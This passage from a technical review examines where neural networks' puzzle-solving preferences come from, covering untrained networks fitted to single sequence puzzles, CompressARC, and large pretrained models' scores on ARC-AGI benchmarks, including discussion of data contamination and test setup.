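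Shang and colleagues tried SNRloss only on SCL, whose shared filters already suited the task. Testing whether it narrows the transformer's gap to SCL would have shown whether a preference in the training objective can replace an architectural restriction.

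## Two limiting cases: untrained networks and large pretrained models

Nearly every network discussed so far combined a structure its designers chose with weights it learned from thousands of puzzles, so it is hard to tell where its preferences came from. Two extreme cases come closer to separating these sources. A network that starts with random weights and has to solve a single puzzle can use only its built-in prior, the preferences that follow from its architecture, training objective and starting weights. A large pretrained model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has little or no structure designed for visual puzzles and depends on a learned prior, the preferences that earlier training on huge amounts of text, code and images left in its weights.

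### Ten steps on a single puzzle

Barak and Loewenstein (2024), in *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, gave each puzzle to a new network with random weights. Their puzzles are simpler than matrices. Five grey-scale images form a sequence, and the solver picks the sixth from four candidates. Each image contains several copies of one shape. The shade, number or size of the shapes rises in equal steps along the sequence, and every other feature stays constant or varies at random.

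Like WReN, the network compares images in pairs. An encoder Z, with three convolutional layers and five fully connected ones, turns each image into a single number. A relation module then scores a pair of images x and y:

R(x, y) = (Z(x) − Z(y) + θ)²

Here θ is a single number that training can adjust. The score is zero when Z(y) exceeds Z(x) by exactly θ, so the module assumes that the relevant feature changes by the same amount at every step. The loss is the average score of the four neighbouring pairs:

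loss = ¼ Σ R(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to 4

The network takes ten small optimisation steps on this loss without access to the candidates. It then places each candidate after the fifth image and picks the one with the lowest score. If the encoder maps the five images to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and θ is 0.2, the loss is zero. A candidate that the encoder maps to 1.1 also scores zero, while one at 0.6 scores (0.9 − 0.6 + 0.2)² = 0.25, so the network chooses the candidate at 1.1.

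Accuracy averaged 0.58, compared with 0.25 for guessing. It was 0.70 when the rising feature was shade, 0.53 for size and 0.50 for number. The network solved some types of puzzle almost perfectly when nothing varied at random, but did worse as the number of distracting features grew.

Memorising similar puzzles cannot explain this, because the network had not been trained on any other puzzle. But the generator raises the feature in equal steps, and the relation module is designed to detect equal steps, so the rule is built into the network even though it is absent from the training data.

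### What the structure contributed

Barak and Loewenstein then changed or froze parts of the network. A frozen part keeps its random starting weights during the ten steps.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network | 0.58 |
| Relation module frozen | 0.58 |
| Convolutional layers frozen | 0.57 |
| Convolutional layers removed | 0.48 |
| Fully connected layers frozen | 0.34 |
| Whole encoder frozen | 0.30 |

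Removing the convolutional layers lowered performance by ten points, but freezing them at their random initial weights barely lowered it. Their contribution therefore came from their arrangement, which builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related, and not from learning. Shade, number and size all affect an image's overall brightness, which is probably why even random filters respond to them.

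The fully connected layers did the learning. A simplified case helps to explain how. Suppose that only the encoder's last weights w can change, so that Z(xᵢ) = w·hᵢ, where hᵢ lists the features that the earlier layers compute for image i. Let dᵢ = hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ be the change from one image to the next. A gradient step on the loss then moves w in the direction

θ(h₅ − h₁) − Σ (w·dᵢ)dᵢ

The first part strengthens the response to features that differ between the first and last images, while the second weakens the response to anything that changes from image to image. A feature that rises throughout the sequence differs greatly between the first and last images, so it gains the most. Measurements on the full network fit this account, since the ten steps made the largest changes to the weights attached to features that varied with image order.

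The method is crude, because a random feature can also increase by chance over five images. The encoder's output also became more correlated with the irrelevant features, though less than with the relevant one. Accuracy was higher on puzzle types where the output followed the relevant feature much more closely than the distracting one.

### Rising rules and an alternating rule

The assumption of equal steps is less restrictive than it seems, because the encoder can transform a feature before the relation module receives it. If size doubles from image to image, for example, an encoder that outputs the logarithm of size gives equal steps. Barak and Loewenstein tested features that rose exponentially or as a square root. For size, accuracy was 0.54 with exponential growth and 0.52 with square-root growth, close to the 0.53 for equal steps. For shade, the accuracies were 0.75 and 0.64, compared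 with 0.70 for equal steps.

When a feature alternated between two values, accuracy was 0.24, which is no better than guessing. The formula for R causes this failure. If the encoder maps the two kinds of image to a and b, a loss of zero requires b − a = θ for one step and a − b = θ for the next, so θ must be 0 and a must equal b. The encoder can therefore reach zero loss only by ignoring the feature that carries the rule. Longer optimisation would not help, because the first and fifth images share the same value and only the part of the gradient that weakens the feature is left.

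This is the clearest case in the literature on visual puzzles of one assumption producing both a success and a failure. In another version, Barak and Loewenstein kept the convolutional layers frozen and replaced the strict relation module with a looser one, a five-layer network that receives the features of both images and does not assume equal steps. It scored 0.59 on the rules with equal steps, so the strict module was not needed for those rules. They tried the alternating rule only with the strict module, so it is unknown whether the looser one would have solved it.

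The puzzles also test only a small part of what solving a Raven matrix requires. Barak and Loewenstein point out that their model finds one regularity in one sequence, whereas a person working on a matrix looks for regularities shared by rows and columns and can break the problem into parts.

### Practice turns experience into a prior

The same network can also learn a prior. Barak and Loewenstein let it practise on 1,000 puzzles that all had the same rising feature and no distractions, without resetting its weights between puzzles. It received no feedback and never saw the candidate answers during practice. They then tested it on the full range of puzzles with that feature.

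| Rising feature | Accuracy without practice | Accuracy after practice on that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Shade | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Size | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Number | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Practice on one feature made the network worse at puzzles about the others, because it had improved by coming to favour the practised feature. A network that favours number, for example, starts at a disadvantage on a puzzle whose rule concerns size.

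Freezing θ during practice raised the average further, to 0.80, possibly because it prevented a useless solution to the loss in which the encoder gives every image the same number and θ is zero. Ten small steps are unlikely to reach this solution, but practice on a thousand puzzles might bring the network closer to it. Freezing θ at a nonzero value rules it out. Freezing the convolutional layers had the opposite effect, limiting the average to 0.65. Random filters were good enough for a single puzzle, but much of the benefit of practice came from improving them.

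Barak and Loewenstein tested whether one network could become good at two features by training networks on 15,000 size puzzles and 15,000 number puzzles. When all the puzzles of one kind came first, the networks lost the first skill while learning the second. Switching between the two kinds every five puzzles let them improve at both, but only if the competing feature had the same fixed value in all the puzzles. A learned prior therefore depends on the mixture and order of the training data as well as the amount.

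### A network fitted to one ARC puzzle

Research on large models mostly uses a different set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver works out the rule and draws the output for a new input, cell by cell, on a grid of up to 30 by 30 cells with ten possible colours, so there are no candidate answers to exploit. Every puzzle is meant to have its own rule, so in a sense the whole test is a held-out split. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the puzzles assume only basic knowledge that people acquire without schooling, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that an object persists.

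Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built a network that solves these puzzles with no earlier training at all. Their program, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights, starts from random values for each puzzle and works as follows:

1. It draws a block of random numbers from normal distributions whose means and variances can change during training.
2. The network turns these numbers into colour probabilities for every cell of every grid in the puzzle, including the missing output.
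3. Training lowers a loss with two parts. One measures how far the distributions have moved from a standard normal distribution, and the other how badly the probabilities match the known grids.
4. After 2,000 steps, which take about 20 minutes, the program reads its answer from the missing grid.

Both parts of the loss measure information. Moving the mean of one random number from 0 to 2 adds 2²/2 = 2 units to the loss, and giving a known cell's true colour a probability of one half adds ln 2, or about 0.7. The network can therefore lower the total by finding regularities that explain many cells at once. Liao and Gu expect the shortest description of the known grids to fill in the missing one correctly, much as the accepted answer to a matrix puzzle is the one with the simplest justification.

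CompressARC solved 20 percent of the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test. A U-Net, a standard convolutional network for images, solved 0.75 percent when trained only on each puzzle's own example pairs. Neither network used outside data, so the difference must come from their design, though they differ in training objective as well as architecture.

A good deal of knowledge is built into the design. The network treats all colours, all orders of the examples, and all rotations and reflections of the grids alike unless a puzzle distinguishes them. Some layers have built-in abilities, such as shifting a pattern by one cell. Liao and Gu say that they engineered the architecture heavily and used the public training puzzles to improve it. Although the network never trained on those puzzles, its designers' study of them may partly explain why CompressARC solved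 more of them (34.75 percent) than of the evaluation puzzles. The evaluation puzzles may also be harder.

### Large pretrained models on ARC-AGI-2

A pretrained model normally receives an ARC grid as rows of numbers. Any priors it has about objects, symmetry or counting come from its training data.

ARC-AGI-2 (2025) is a harder version of the test. Many of its puzzles combine several rules, or make the rule depend on a cue. In one, the colour of each shape's outline determines which side of the grid the solver must stack it on. Chollet and colleagues recruited 407 people from the general public to try candidate puzzles. Every puzzle in the final evaluation sets was solvable by at least two people, and on average 75 percent of attempts at a puzzle succeeded.

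OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 percent on ARC Prize's test in May 2025. Chollet and colleagues do not treat scores below 5 percent as meaningful, so this amounts to a failure. Eighteen months later, the foundation's score list, *Results*, showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent. The table gives some of the systems' scores in percent.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber, the 2020 contest winner | May 2025 | 17.0 | 1.6 |
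| o3 (medium setting) | May 2025 | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | October 2026 | 22.7 | 1.9 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 2026 | 84.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 |

Icecuber used program search, which tries many possible programs until one reproduces the examples. Both this method and o3, which had a learned prior, did poorly on the new puzzles. By late 2026 the best pretrained models solved nearly all of them.

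These scores show that a system can solve puzzles with unfamiliar rules without any part designed for rows, objects or relations. They challenge the view that transfer requires a dedicated relational module. The theory predicts that such transfer depends on preferences from some source, and in these models they come largely from data.

Models with few puzzle-specific parts can get very different scores, so weak built-in structure alone can't explain GPT-6.2's success. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Inkling 2 Mini are also general-purpose models, and they scored 1.9 and 49.3 percent within weeks of GPT-6.2. What each model learned, and how it works on the puzzle, must account for much of the difference.

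*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on that year's contest, reports that CompressARC scored 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its own answer, scored 8 percent, also without general pretraining. Small networks with well-chosen structure can solve some tasks with almost no data, but so far they score far below large pretrained models.

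### Data, computing and test setup

Nearly everything, including the training data, changed at once between o3 and GPT-6.2. Chollet and colleagues reported in 2026 that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle. ARC uses those colours, but the instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They infer that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, and that a model can in effect overfit even a secret test if the public puzzles are similar enough to it. They could not measure how much this raised scores.

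Given the contest results, leaked answers are unlikely to explain the whole rise. Contest entries run without internet access, and their final scores come from puzzles that the organisers have never exposed to commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry on these puzzles scored 24.03 percent in 2025 and 91.25 percent in 2026, when four teams passed 85 percent. Familiarity with the style of the puzzles could still have helped.

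Scores also depend on how much computation is spent on each puzzle. Developers can wrap a model in a refinement loop, a program that has it propose a rule, test the rule on the example pairs and revise it. One such program, from the company Poetiq and checked by Chollet and colleagues, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. A matrix solver such as WReN can't use extra computation this way, because it scores each candidate answer only once.

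The effect of the setup is larger still on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in which the solver must discover the rules of small interactive games by playing them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled, with no change to the model itself, when the software around it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup. A score on this test therefore depends partly on how much the setup lets a model remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the later GPT-6 Astra chooses which strategy notes to carry forward as it plays and keeps track of objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans.

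In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, the contestant Frieder (2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 percent on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The system starts from an open language model with 176 billion weights, more than two million times as many as CompressARC has. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. One of the selected entries also used weights from further training by reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

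A controlled test of built-in structure would compare two large models, one with a relational restriction and one without, trained on the same data with the same computing budget and run in the same setup. The ARC scores include no such pair. They come from finished systems, whose developers chose the architecture, data and procedure together.

Researchers also disagree about how far a learned prior reaches. Chollet and colleagues (2026) argue that the reasoning of current models is tied to the knowledge their training covered, in a way that human reasoning is not. Barak and Loewenstein's network showed the same pattern on a tiny scale, since training on number improved its performance on number but worsened it on size. Broader training makes such gaps harder to find, as scores since the 2026 report have shown. Chollet and colleagues also judged that the systems of January 2026 needed mainly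 engineering to reach high accuracy on ARC-AGI-2, and the leading models reached it by the end of the year. Their explanation of why models succeed is harder to test, because nobody outside the companies can check which rules the training data already contained.
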